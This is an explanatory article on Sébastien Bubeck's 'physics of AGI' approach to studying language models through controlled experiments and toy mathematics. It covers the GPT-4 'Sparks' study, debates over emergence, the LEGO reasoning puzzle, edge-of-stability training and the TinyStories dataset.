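# Sébastien Bubeck's "physics of AGI": studying language models through controlled experiments

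## Bubeck's proposal and the part played by the GPT-4 study

"Physics of AGI" is a name for studying large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, through small controlled experiments and simplified mathematics. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. Sébastien Bubeck, a French-American theorist known for his work on optimisation and online learning, proposed the name in March 2023. At the time he led the Machine Learning Foundations group at Microsoft Research in Redmond, which later ran a project called "Physics of AGI".

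A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a stretch of text. To write, it adds its prediction to the text and predicts again. Nearly all such models today are transformers, neural networks with many stacked layers that use a mechanism called attention to process each token in light of the others. A network's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine what it does, and its size is usually measured by how many it has. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion. Developers set these numbers through training, which begins with pretraining on a broad mass of text. Fine-tuning is a later, shorter round on narrower data. Most training text is ordinary human writing, but researchers can also create synthetic data with a rule or another language model. Sometimes test questions, or close variants of them, end up in the training data. This contamination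 inflates test scores and makes it impossible to tell ability from recall.

### The waterfall and the pure water

Bubeck wanted to explain emergence, the appearance in larger models, or models trained on more data, of abilities that smaller ones lack. He gave the example of a Google model on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023), in the month OpenAI announced GPT-4. He said the model could handle language at 8 billion parameters, could suddenly translate at 60 billion, and could explain jokes at 500 billion. He wanted to know why particular abilities appeared at particular sizes. He thought the existing tools of machine learning were nearly useless for this, because the field had developed around teaching a machine one well-defined task, and these models have no such task. Physicists have long studied systems of many interacting particles whose joint behaviour is hard to predict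 from the individual particles.

Bubeck proposed borrowing two methods from physicists. The first is the controlled experiment. Someone who watches a waterfall and returns in winter to find it frozen will never work out the phases of water from those observations alone. They need to study pure water, free of stone and algae. GPT-4 and Google's LaMDA are like the waterfall, and the equivalent of studying pure water is to train small models on data the researcher fully determines, changing one factor at a time. The second method is the toy mathematical model. The theorist removes detail until a simple equation is left, works out how it behaves, and then checks whether the prediction holds in real training.

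The same pair of methods appears a month earlier in *Physics of AI*, a talk by Bubeck that Microsoft Research posted on 20 February 2023. There he added that the mathematics need not be fully rigorous. This is a notable concession from someone who made his name proving theorems, and it makes experiments more important, because an argument with gaps in its derivation has to rely on agreement with real training. He illustrated the talk with two papers, one on LEGO, a reasoning puzzle for transformers, and one on how a small network comes to form threshold units. Both papers are older than the name "physics of AGI" (in the podcast he placed LEGO a year back), so the name described work that he and his colleagues had already done.

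Microsoft Research's *Physics of AGI* (2023), the web page of the later project, gives two aims: to understand how intelligence emerges in language models, and to use this understanding to improve that intelligence. An experiment serves the first aim if it isolates a cause, whatever the scores, while a model can serve the second by scoring well even if no one can explain why. This distinction matters for TinyStories and the phi models, which came after the proposal.

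The analogy also depends on the small system being the same kind of thing as the large one. This is true of pure water and a waterfall, but researchers have to show case by case that it is true of a small transformer trained on puzzles and GPT-4.

### What the GPT-4 study observed

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", which Bubeck wrote with thirteen co-authors and released in March 2023, studies GPT-4 directly. The team had access to the model while OpenAI was still developing it. Axios reported in *Where AI evolves from here* that they found it could solve new and difficult problems in mathematics, coding, vision, medicine, law and psychology without special prompting. They judged it a significant step towards AGI, by which they meant broad abilities, including reasoning, planning and learning from experience, at or above the human level. In one test they asked it how to stack a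 book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, and it gave a plausible plan. The team did not choose the training data, vary the size of the model or retrain it with something left out, so the study is observational. It gives Bubeck's programme a phenomenon to explain.

Bubeck distrusted benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions the field usually uses to measure progress, and his first reason was contamination. He did not know what data OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, so any public test might be in it. Google's benchmark collection BIG-Bench contained a hidden code meant to reveal such leaks, and GPT-4 could reproduce it. Bubeck concluded that GPT-4 had been trained on the whole collection. The code shows only that some text containing it was in the training data, but that is enough to make the test unreliable.

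He also thought that tests built for people rest on hidden assumptions about the test-taker. GPT-4 passed mock interviews for software engineers, and on the Amazon one it outscored every human user of the practice site. These interviews don't test whether the candidate will remember today's work tomorrow, because any person would, but GPT-4 would not. He found tests built for narrow AI systems too easy and poorly suited to open-ended work. For example, if a model writes a film review unlike the human one in the answer key, it is unclear whether the model's review is worse or better.

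He instead asked for things he believed nobody had put online. One night he asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language mathematicians use to produce diagrams by writing code. To do this, a model has to write commands that place shapes so that they form a horn, head, legs and tail when rendered. The drawing was imperfect, but it had the parts of a unicorn. Bubeck reasoned that nobody would draw a unicorn in a mathematical language, so GPT-4 had no such drawing to copy and must have grasped the concept. He said that further experiments had confirmed this.

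The middle step is the weak one because it depends on a claim about training data that Bubeck could not inspect. He had set benchmarks aside for the same reason. Even if the data contained no unicorns drawn in TikZ, it may have contained horses. Wholesale copying still seems a poor explanation, and GPT-4 probably at least recombined familiar pieces. One drawing is not enough to determine how much recombination amounts to having a concept.

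Bubeck's favourite example of failure starts with the sum 3 × 7 + 21 × 27, which equals 588, and asks for a change to one digit that produces a different given total. He named no target, but 595 can serve as an illustration. Changing a digit of 21 moves the total by a multiple of 27, changing a digit of 27 moves it by a multiple of 21, and changing the lone 7 moves it by a multiple of 3. Only changing the 3 to a 4 adds the required 7. A person finds this by trying candidates before answering. GPT-4 named a digit at once, more or less at random. Its mistake then became part of the text from which it predicted the next token, so it went on to produce more errors to justify the first.

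This observation, unlike the unicorn, comes with a testable mechanism. If GPT-4 fails because it produces an answer before working through the steps, then making it write out those steps should help, and Bubeck reported that it did with ordinary arithmetic. He suspected that predicting one token at a time might be good enough for training and a handicap only when the model generates text. All of this concerns GPT-4 as it was in early 2023.

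Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, called the paper an example of companies "co-opting the research paper format into P.R. pitches", as quoted by PYMNTS in *Microsoft's 'General Artificial Intelligence' Claims Spark Debate*. According to Sap, the team concedes in the introduction that its approach is subjective and informal and may not meet the rigorous standards of scientific evaluation. The concession is honest, but it does not help readers check the results. Outsiders had no access to the developing model that the team had tested, and without its training data they could not establish which of its answers were new. Ece Kamar, a co-author, acknowledged that the behaviours "are not always consistent", as WinBuzzer (2023) reported. This adds a second difficulty, since we can learn little from a striking output until we know how often the model produces one like it.

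### Intelligence as latent structure

Bubeck's explanation for what he had seen starts from an older finding about image recognition. When researchers trained a network to sort photographs into cats, dogs and cars, its first layers came to detect edges, although the training objective didn't mention them. Images are made of edges, so detecting edges helps a network interpret them. More generally, he said, deep learning extracts the latent structure of whatever data it gets. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on data so large and diverse that, in his words, "the only latent structure that unifies all of this data is intelligence".

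He called this a crazy sentence, and then a reasonable hypothesis, and he expected people to spend years and perhaps decades finding out whether it is correct. Going from edges to intelligence is a large step, because researchers can locate and examine an edge detector in a network, but nobody has said what to look for in the case of intelligence. The claim also depends heavily on the word "only", since a big enough network might predict text very well using many separate tricks that nothing unifies. Telling the two possibilities apart would require a case where researchers know the data fully and can watch whether variety in the data produces a more general method. Bubeck offered LEGO as such a case.

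### Has the word "emergence" been earned?

In a widely used 2022 definition, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and impossible to predict by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the sudden jumps in performance come from the metrics researchers use.

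Suppose that a model's average error per token (its cross-entropy loss) falls smoothly as the number of parameters $N$ grows, following $(N/c)^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ negative. The probability of getting one token right is then

$$p = \exp\left(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\right),$$

which rises smoothly too. Now give a mark only if all $L$ tokens of the answer are right. If errors are independent (they are not quite, as the three acknowledge), the chance of a mark is about $p^L$. For an answer of five tokens, let $p$ go from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9. The chance of a perfect answer goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, which on a graph looks like an ability switching on. The expected number of wrong tokens meanwhile falls in even steps, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

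Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 family, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit ones. When they scored the outputs by exact match, performance on the longer answers showed the familiar jump. When they scored the same outputs by the number of token corrections needed, performance improved steadily. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance on exact match, where earlier plots had shown them at zero. In BIG-Bench, they found that over 92% of the emergent abilities others had claimed appeared under just two all-or-nothing measures, exact match and a multiple-choice grade. They could not query most other model families, so they used published results for those.

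Bubeck's own example does poorly by this standard. It uses three model sizes, and a judge decides whether or not each model can explain jokes. Such a test would show a jump almost regardless of how the ability changed between those sizes.

Three papers reply to this argument. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares scores on exam-style benchmarks with pretraining loss, and finds that performance starts to improve only once the loss drops below a certain point, even on continuous measures. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects to the formula Schaeffer and colleagues used to screen BIG-Bench for jumps. Under that formula, four models of increasing size that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below the cut-off, although most people would call that a jump. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based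 Language Models* (2025) reports breaks that occur together in several continuous measures, in models small enough to count as Bubeck's pure water. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. Many published jumps seem to have been artefacts of scoring, but some may be real. A smooth rise in $p$ needs an explanation as much as a sudden one does, so Bubeck's question about the jokes remains even if the jump was an artefact.

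In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) raise a different objection. They point out that in the science of complex systems, emergence requires a new, shorter description that still predicts what the system will do, whether or not the change is sudden. Fluid dynamics, for example, uses bulk quantities such as mass and pressure and can ignore the position of each molecule. By this standard, researchers can't call a language model's abilities emergent from test scores alone; they also have to find the corresponding variables inside the network. The paper discusses one candidate, a transformer trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello, which seemed to have formed an internal map of the board. But another study described the supposed map as a large bag of heuristics, and the evidence that it drives the model's predictions is weak.

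They also draw a distinction between water and language models that bears on the waterfall analogy. Water gets its phases from huge numbers of identical parts that follow simple rules, whereas a language model gets its structure from the text it is trained on. Temperature is also a single variable, while "scale" combines billions of interdependent parameters and all that text. If this is right, an experimenter who wants the equivalent of pure water has to consider the data at least as carefully as the size of the network. It also suggests an alternative to Bubeck's hypothesis, in which training on so much language may in effect program the network one ability at a time, without a compact inner model ever forming.

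Bubeck and Krakauer's group disagree about intelligence partly because they define it differently. Krakauer and colleagues reserve the word for doing more with less, and compare language models to calculators, which have long beaten people at arithmetic without being called intelligent. Bubeck looks for breadth, reasoning and the capacity to interact, and said in the podcast that optimality has nothing to do with intelligence. They are much closer on method. Bubeck wanted a toy model to provide a simple equation that predicts how a real network will behave, and Krakauer and colleagues would accept that kind of equation as evidence.

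### The test of new mathematics

Bubeck thought that producing new knowledge, such as a proof of a theorem that no human knew how to prove, would be an unambiguous test. GPT-4 could not do this, and he considered it plausible, though not certain, that a later system would. He then complicated the test by imagining that GPT-5 proves the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, and writes the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, but that no human can understand the concepts in it. He guessed that the hypothesis would count as proven, but asked whether this was what people had really wanted.

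In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified all 17 million lines of it as correct. The proof meets the demand for new knowledge, with a mathematician guiding the work, but it does not show whether intelligence is the latent structure of text. It also does not resolve Bubeck's worry about understanding. Rubinstein's human-readable guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), already runs to 265 pages, and its draft of 22 November still relies on thirteen intermediate statements that it does not prove outright.

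## A reasoning puzzle and a solvable model of training

LEGO is a puzzle about plus and minus signs. Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, designed it to study how a transformer learns to follow a chain of reasoning, and Bubeck was one of the six authors. The name is short for Learning Equality and Group Operations. A puzzle consists of short clauses in scrambled order, for example:

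a = +1; b = −a; e = +b; d = −f; c = +d; f = +e

The solver has to work out whether each letter is 1 or −1. Only the value of a is given, so the chain begins there. Since b is the opposite of a, b = −1. Then e = b = −1 and f = e = −1. Since d is the opposite of f, d = 1, and c = d = 1. (The answer printed in the paper does not follow from the clauses.) Each step requires finding the other place where a letter occurs and then applying a sign. With ten or more clauses there are over a billion possible puzzles, so a network can't memorise them all. The researchers also know exactly what is in the data.

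Most of the experiments used chains of 12 letters and 120,000 training puzzles. The network reads the whole puzzle at once and outputs 1 or −1 for each letter, so guessing scores 50%. In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained the network with correct answers for only the first six letters of each chain, then tested it on all twelve. This measures length extrapolation, the ability to solve reasoning chains longer than those in training. Training and test puzzles all contained twelve clauses, at random positions, so a network could not fail merely because the test input was longer.

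They compared two transformers from Google, BERT and ALBERT. Both fill in blanks in a text, unlike GPT-4. The versions in the study have 12 layers each. BERT has separate parameters for each layer, while ALBERT uses the same parameters for all 12.

When the researchers trained BERT and ALBERT from scratch with answers for all twelve letters, both networks could solve new puzzles. When the training included answers for only the first six, BERT did somewhat better than guessing on the seventh letter but not on later ones. ALBERT was nearly perfect on the seventh and eighth and beat chance on the ninth. A conventional test, with puzzles like the training ones, would have shown no difference between them.

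### Loops and shortcuts

A person would solve LEGO with a loop, each time finding a letter whose value can now be worked out and solving it. ALBERT seems well suited to this because it repeats the same computation at every layer. Zhang and colleagues left the network unchanged and trained a simple classifier on the output of each layer, to find the earliest layer at which each letter's value could be read off. If the network runs a loop, the number of solved letters should grow in proportion to the number of layers. The relation was closer to a straight line in ALBERT than in BERT, though not perfectly straight. They also trained ALBERT with a number of layers that varied at random between 6 and 12. This should encourage looping, because extra rounds of a finished loop should do no harm, and it did improve extrapolation.

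Other results in the same paper fit the loop explanation less well. A loop that solves one letter per layer can't solve 20 letters in 12 layers. Yet when the researchers used chains of 20, with answers for the first 14, extrapolation improved, most clearly in a BERT that Google had already pretrained. They concluded that these networks might have found a more compact method. The evidence that sharing parameters across layers helps is good, but the evidence that it helps by producing a loop is weaker. The benefit doesn't seem to come from having fewer parameters, because a BERT narrowed to match ALBERT's parameter count failed even on puzzles like those in training.

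The networks trained from scratch also found a shortcut. The last letter of a chain is the only one that appears once, and its value depends only on whether the number of minus signs is even or odd. In the example above, c appears once and there are two minus signs, so a network can get c = 1 without working out b, e, f or d. When Zhang and colleagues supplied all twelve answers, both networks learned the last letter before almost all the others, which suggests that they were counting signs. Even repeating the clause b = −a breaks the shortcut, because it adds a minus sign without changing the answer.

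To measure the damage, they compared networks trained on the first five letters plus the last one with networks trained on the first five alone. The first group extrapolated worse despite having more information. This is the kind of controlled experiment Bubeck wanted. It also supports his distrust of benchmarks for a reason other than contamination, because a network can score well with a method that fails when the problem changes slightly.

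### What pretraining supplied

Zhang and colleagues then took the BERT that Google had pretrained on Wikipedia and a collection of books and fine-tuned it on LEGO. It learned in far fewer passes through the data than the BERT trained from scratch, and it extrapolated much better. Performance stayed the same when they replaced "=" and "−" with arbitrary tokens, which suggests that the advantage didn't come from learning the meaning of those symbols during pretraining.

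They found a better explanation in the attention heads. A head is a part of a layer that sets how much information each token takes from each of the others, and BERT has twelve in every layer. Before any training on LEGO, some heads in the pretrained BERT linked each token to the other copies of the same token, wherever they were. Zhang and colleagues called these association heads. Others, which they called manipulation heads, linked each token to its near neighbours. LEGO needs association heads to carry the value of the variable *a* from one clause to another, and manipulation heads to carry it across the equals sign.

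To test whether these heads cause the advantage, the researchers built them into a BERT with random parameters. They picked two heads at random in each layer and trained one to link identical tokens and the other to link neighbours, using random strings of tokens and no real text. When they then trained this network on LEGO, it recovered much of the advantage of pretraining and avoided the shortcut. In a harder version of the puzzle, based on the six symmetries of a triangle, it matched and even outperformed the pretrained network, though none of the networks got usefully beyond one extra letter.

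Bubeck described this work differently in the Microsoft Research podcast. In his account, network A trains on systems of linear equations, and network B trains on the same equations plus Wikipedia. Network A can solve systems with three variables but fails at four or five, where network B succeeds. He said the diverse data "forced it to come up with unifying principles", which the network then combined to solve the task. He used the result to support his broader hypothesis that intelligence is the latent structure of diverse text.

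The experiment supports only part of this. It shows that pretraining on ordinary text leaves reusable attention patterns in a network, which could fairly be called general components, and that these patterns help with an unrelated puzzle. But the researchers did not test whether variety in the text produced them. That would require pretraining on texts of equal length but different variety, and Zhang and colleagues used an already trained model whose training data Google had chosen. Random strings were also enough to install the patterns once the target patterns were known. The paper concludes more modestly that pretraining may succeed because it provides a better starting point, without the network needing to store complex knowledge.

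Zhang and colleagues also used the finding to build a variant of BERT that kept some ordinary heads, fixed others in advance to patterns such as association, and handled neighbouring tokens with a less compute-intensive operation. It reached a slightly lower loss than BERT on the standard pretraining task (1.47 against 1.49) and almost the same score on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test (88.1 against 88.2), with less computation overall. A version with no ordinary heads did clearly worse, with a loss of 1.66 and a score of 82.5, so the patterns that suffice for LEGO don't cover everything BERT does with language.

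### LEGO after 2022

BERT and ALBERT had to solve LEGO puzzles in a single pass. In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025), Huang, Wen and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer that writes out each intermediate value before moving on to the next. They proved that ordinary training teaches such a network to solve LEGO chains, and that the structure of the puzzle determines how far the network can extrapolate.

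In the plus-and-minus version, for any two values, exactly one operation turns the first into the second. For puzzles with this property, a network trained on chains of fixed length can solve much longer ones, up to a length that grows as a power of the longest chain the setting allows. In another version, the operations shuffle five objects and the task is to track one of them. Many different shuffles move it from the second place to the fourth, and irrelevant clauses then draw attention away from the relevant one. For this version, the proof guarantees extrapolation only to a fixed multiple of the training length. Huang and colleagues also proved that the network can get past this limit by training on its own written solutions, doubling the length each time. Their experiments showed the same contrast between the two kinds of puzzle.

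The proof strengthens the case for LEGO as a model system, since theorists can now derive a behaviour that experimenters had only observed. It also fits Bubeck's observation that GPT-4 did better at arithmetic when it wrote out its steps. But the proof covers a network that is far smaller than BERT and answers in a different way, so it does not explain why ALBERT did better than BERT in 2022.

In *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026) compared BERT and ALBERT again by training both on three related LEGO tasks in succession, each using a different reflection of a triangle. ALBERT learned the later tasks faster, as expected if it had learned a general method on the first. BERT benefited less from the earlier tasks, and one of its four training runs failed to learn the new ones at all. Both networks almost completely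 forgot the earlier tasks, but mixing in as little as 1% of the old examples nearly eliminated the forgetting.

To see how the networks worked, Redman and colleagues trained smaller versions with one head per layer. In ALBERT, each clause drew mainly on the clause before it in the chain, as a loop would require. In BERT's later layers, every clause drew on one token in the first clause, which looks more like a shortcut. They then tested chains that mixed operations from different tasks. Both networks did poorly, and only ALBERT recovered when trained on gradually combined chains, apparently because BERT's shortcut had become hard to unlearn. These results make the loop more plausible, but Redman and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that these attention patterns carry out the computation. Changing the patterns and checking how the answers change would be a more direct test.

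### Training at the edge of stability

The other half of Bubeck's method is to replace the network with an equation. Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues did this in *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"* (first released in 2022 and presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2023) to study why a network sometimes has to train unstably to learn something useful.

Networks learn by gradient descent. A loss function $L$ measures the network's error, and each update moves every parameter $w$ a little way downhill:

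$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta L'(w_t).$$

The step size $\eta$, also called the learning rate, sets how far each update moves $w$. In a simple valley, $L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda w^2$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature, each update multiplies $w$ by $1 - \eta\lambda$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 15$, the factor is −0.5, so $w$ jumps to the other side of the valley but ends up closer to the bottom. With $\lambda = 25$, the factor is −1.5, and each jump is bigger than the last. The jumps grow whenever $\lambda$ is above $2/\eta$, which is 20 here.

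A real network has many parameters, and researchers call the largest curvature in any direction its sharpness. According to the textbook argument, training is stable only while the sharpness stays below $2/\eta$. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness commonly rises until it reaches about $2/\eta$ and then hovers there, while the loss goes up and down but falls in the long run. They called this the edge of stability.

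### Why a neuron needs a threshold

Ahn and colleagues chose a task in which a network must determine the sign of a weak signal hidden in noise. The input is a list of $d$ numbers, each containing random noise of typical size 1. One number, at a random position, also contains a signal of either $+\lambda$ or $-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the signal's strength. The task is a simple case of sparse coding.

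The network has two groups of neurons, one responding to positive numbers and one to negative numbers. Each neuron adds a bias $b$ to its input and outputs the result if it is positive, and zero otherwise. The network's three adjustable parameters are $b$, which all the neurons share, and one output weight for each group.

A negative bias makes the neuron ignore small inputs. Suppose that $d = 200$, the signal has strength 3, and the two output weights are equal and opposite. With $b = 0$, the network in effect adds up the whole list, so the signal of 3 is mixed with accumulated noise of typical size 14. With $b = -2$, the signal shrinks to about 1.1 on average, but the noise shrinks much more, to about 1.5. Bubeck called such a threshold the most basic element of reasoning. That overstates what a noise filter does, though large networks do use thresholds as building blocks.

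In simulations with $d = 200$, the bias barely moved at step sizes of 0.000025 and 0.00025. At 0.0025 it fell noticeably, while the loss went up and down and the sum of the output weights swung widely. Ahn and colleagues used proportionally fewer updates for larger step sizes, so the bias did not fall more merely because the larger steps added up to a greater distance.

### Deriving the transition

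To explain this, they began with an even simpler loss, $\ell(xy)$, where $x$ and $y$ are the only parameters and $\ell$ is a valley with its lowest point at zero. The loss is lowest wherever $x = 0$ or $y = 0$. With very small steps, training keeps $y^2 - x^2$ constant, so a starting point with $y > x > 0$ leads to a point where $x = 0$ and $y^2$ equals the starting value of $y^2 - x^2$. The sharpness at that point is $y^2$, once $\ell$ has been scaled to have curvature 1 at its lowest point. Close to it, gradient descent gives

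$$x_{t+1} \approx (1 - \eta y_t^2)\,x_t.$$

If $y^2$ is below $2/\eta$, $x$ shrinks to zero and training ends. Above that limit, $x$ bounces from side to side with growing swings, but each bounce also reduces $y$. This flattens the valley until $y^2$ drops below $2/\eta$ and the bouncing dies out. With a step size of 1/4, the limit is 8. Starting from $x = 3$ and $y = 4$, where $y^2 - x^2$ is 7, training settles without this bouncing. Starting from $x = 3$ and $y = 6$, where $y^2 - x^2$ is 27, training bounces until the sharpness is close to 8.

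The noise-filtering network behaves in almost the same way. Early in training, the sum of its output weights, multiplied by $d$, plays the part of $x$. Call this quantity $A$. The average output of a neuron that receives only noise, $g(b)$, plays the part of $y$. Near $A = 0$,

$$A_{t+1} \approx \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\eta d^2 g(b_t)^2\right)A_t.$$

Training starts with $b = 0$, where $g(0)^2 = 1/(2\pi)$. The swings in $A$ grow if $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta d^2 g(0)^2$ is greater than 2, which means

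$$\eta > \frac{8\pi}{d^2}.$$

Above this value, the bouncing drives $b$ down, since a more negative bias reduces $g(b)$ and restores stability. Below it, $b$ stays practically at zero and the network never learns to filter. For $d = 200$, the formula gives $8\pi/40{,}000$, or about 0.00063. In the simulation of the three-parameter network, the bias changed abruptly at a step size of around 0.0006. The simplified equation thus predicted the threshold in the fuller system, as Bubeck's proposal requires.

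### From the equation to real networks

Ahn and colleagues proved the transition for the simplified equations, under mild conditions on where training starts. They reached those equations from the three-parameter network by an approximation, which they checked numerically. Even that network's design assumes that the signal sits in a single position of the list. The more natural problem, where the network has to learn how the signal is represented, remained unsolved, although simulations with 2,000 neurons showed the same fall in the bias.

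They also trained ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Larger step sizes again produced more negative biases, and the network's average output oscillated. Because they set the step size themselves, they could tell that it caused the biases to fall. But the bouncing may not be the reason, because a larger step changes many other things in a network of that size.

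Bubeck went further in the podcast, saying that instability in training matters "for learning and for emergence". The paper provides a clear example for learning, but the claim about emergence needs more evidence. In the examples that prompted his programme, abilities such as explaining a joke appeared as models grew. Ahn and colleagues studied a very different task, filtering noise, and found their jump by changing the step size. Their formula also contains $d$, so at a fixed step size a large enough system would cross the threshold. But $d$ sets both the length of the input and the number of neurons, and nothing in the paper connects this threshold to the sizes at which language models gain abilities.

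Later work brought the theory closer to practice. In *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, Gan (2026) extended the analysis to networks with many parameters, whose minima form a continuous surface. Near that surface, training can bounce steadily across the valley while drifting along it towards flatter ground, much as $x$ bounces while $y$ shrinks. Gan proved that training then converges if the valley has a suitable shape. This left open why real networks tend to have valleys of that shape, and why their sharpness rises to the edge. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives two conditions for the rise. The sharpness at which training would stabilise has to exceed the initial sharpness, and the effective learning rate has to leave room for an increase.

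Language models are a harder case because developers train them on small random batches of data and adjust the step size separately for each parameter. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, tested models of up to 787 million parameters. At points during pretraining, they replaced the loss with its local quadratic approximation and simulated training at other step sizes. They first corrected for directions in which the loss curves downwards, which make the approximation diverge at any step size. In one example, the simulation was stable at the actual step size and diverged when they increased it by 20%, while real training was largely unaffected. They found this edge of stability in most of their runs, but it disappeared when the step size or the batches became small enough. So Bubeck was right that the instability deserves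 attention in language models, but Cai and colleagues did not test whether it gives the models any of their abilities.

### The dispute over a physics of deep learning

Ahn and colleagues called their approach "physics-style" and cited the LEGO paper as an example of it. Researchers disagree about how close such work is to a real theory. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that one is already emerging and propose to call it learning mechanics. They point out that researchers know the rule that updates a network's parameters and can record every value. Networks are hard to understand because they are complex, and physicists have often dealt with complexity through solvable cases and simple laws about bulk quantities. The edge of stability is one of their main examples of such a law. They acknowledge that current nonlinear toy models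 each capture only part of the learning process, and that no framework yet unites these models.

The threshold-neuron result fits their description well because it predicts a number that an experiment can prove wrong. But learning mechanics is mainly about quantities such as loss and sharpness, while Bubeck wanted to explain abilities. Even a successful theory of these quantities would still need to be linked to abilities, and the work on emergence suggests that this link is difficult even to measure.

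Ziming Liu considers talk of a "Newtonian mechanics" of AI premature. In *Physics of AI Requires Mindset Shifts*, Liu (2025) compares the field to astronomy in the time of Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of the planets before Kepler found regularities in them and Newton explained those regularities. Liu thinks AI researchers haven't yet collected enough observations, partly because journals and conferences want either better performance or a complete story. Liu also thinks researchers abandon toy models too early, as soon as one produces the result they hoped for, and should keep studying a toy model until they understand it from every angle.

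LEGO supports this last complaint. Zhang and colleagues noticed that a 12-layer network extrapolated better on chains of 20 letters than on shorter ones. Their account of the loop did not predict this, and they left the question to future work. Four years later, Redman and colleagues still had to infer ALBERT's method from pictures of its attention.

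## TinyStories: small models trained on simple synthetic stories

TinyStories is a collection of short children's stories written by language models to train other, very small language models. Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li, Bubeck's colleagues at Microsoft Research, built it and described it in *TinyStories* (2023). Both had co-written the GPT-4 study. Their paper, dated a month after Bubeck's proposal, applies his first method, the controlled experiment, to English.

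Eldan and Li wanted to know why small models write so badly. GPT-2-small, with about 125 million parameters, rarely stays coherent for more than a few words. English itself might be too hard for a network of that size, or the network might have little capacity left for grammar and reasoning after learning facts from the enormous range of subjects in ordinary training text. To distinguish between these explanations, they needed text that contained grammar, facts and reasoning but covered very few subjects.

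TinyStories also had a practical motive. In *The Tiny Model Revolution*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Li recalled that image researchers could test an idea in a day on small datasets such as CIFAR-10, while language researchers had nothing similar. Existing synthetic datasets covered things like arithmetic and string matching, but Li wanted real language. TinyStories differs from LEGO mainly in this respect.

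### Random words as a source of variety

A language model asked for a million simple stories will mostly repeat itself. When Eldan asked GPT-4 for short stories with no other instructions, about a fifth were about children scared of a playground slide. He got this result even at a high temperature setting, which makes the model's choice of words more random. Li thought that without further guidance the model was producing the most likely story.

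Eldan and Li collected about 1,500 basic words that a child of three or four would know. For each story, they drew one verb, one noun and one adjective at random, along with features such as dialogue, a plot twist or a bad ending, and asked GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to write a story using all of them. One prompt required "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient", some dialogue and a bad ending. GPT-3.5 wrote about Lily, who decorates her room in an ancient house until thunder shakes it and the roof falls on her decorations. No stock plot contains those three words, so the model could not reuse one.

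If the 1,500 words divide evenly into verbs, nouns and adjectives, they allow 125 million combinations of one of each. Eldan put the dataset at about 1.5 million stories, which would cover only around 1% of those combinations and leave plenty of new ones for testing.

The stories are still formulaic. Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, found "once upon a time" in 59% of them. For their own dataset, they replaced the random words with a random theme, topic, style and narrative device. They also specified the type and first letter of each story's opening word. The most common four-word phrase in the new stories, "took a deep breath", appears in about 7% of them. *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), which describes a competition on recognising similar stories, reports that language models also produced repetitive stories at first.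 The organisers added seed topics such as "love triangle" to their prompts and used several models. Soon after TinyStories, Microsoft researchers applied random constraints to programming exercises for the phi models.

### A language model as the grader

Most benchmarks for language models expected a single word or short phrase as the answer, so they were unsuitable for judging stories. Eldan and Li wrote about 50 story openings, most of which stopped mid-sentence, and had each model complete every opening ten times. They asked GPT-4 to grade the completions as if a student had written them. GPT-4 wrote an assessment, then gave marks out of ten for grammar, creativity and consistency with the opening. To test instruction-following, Eldan and Li trained more models on a version of the dataset in which each story comes after a set of requirements, such as a summary or a list of words to include.

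These are some of the average scores. Width is the number of values the network uses to represent each token.

| Model | Grammar | Consistency | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, width 64 | 6.19 | 4.75 | 4.34 |
| 12 layers, width 128 | 7.25 | 7.20 | 6.94 |
| 1 layer, width 768 | 7.35 | 7.25 | 5.81 |
| 2 layers, width 768 | 8.01 | 8.42 | 7.97 |
| 8 layers, width 768 | 8.62 | 9.34 | 8.36 |
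| GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) | 6.43 | 6.04 | – |
| GPT-4 | 8.75 | 9.93 | 9.31 |

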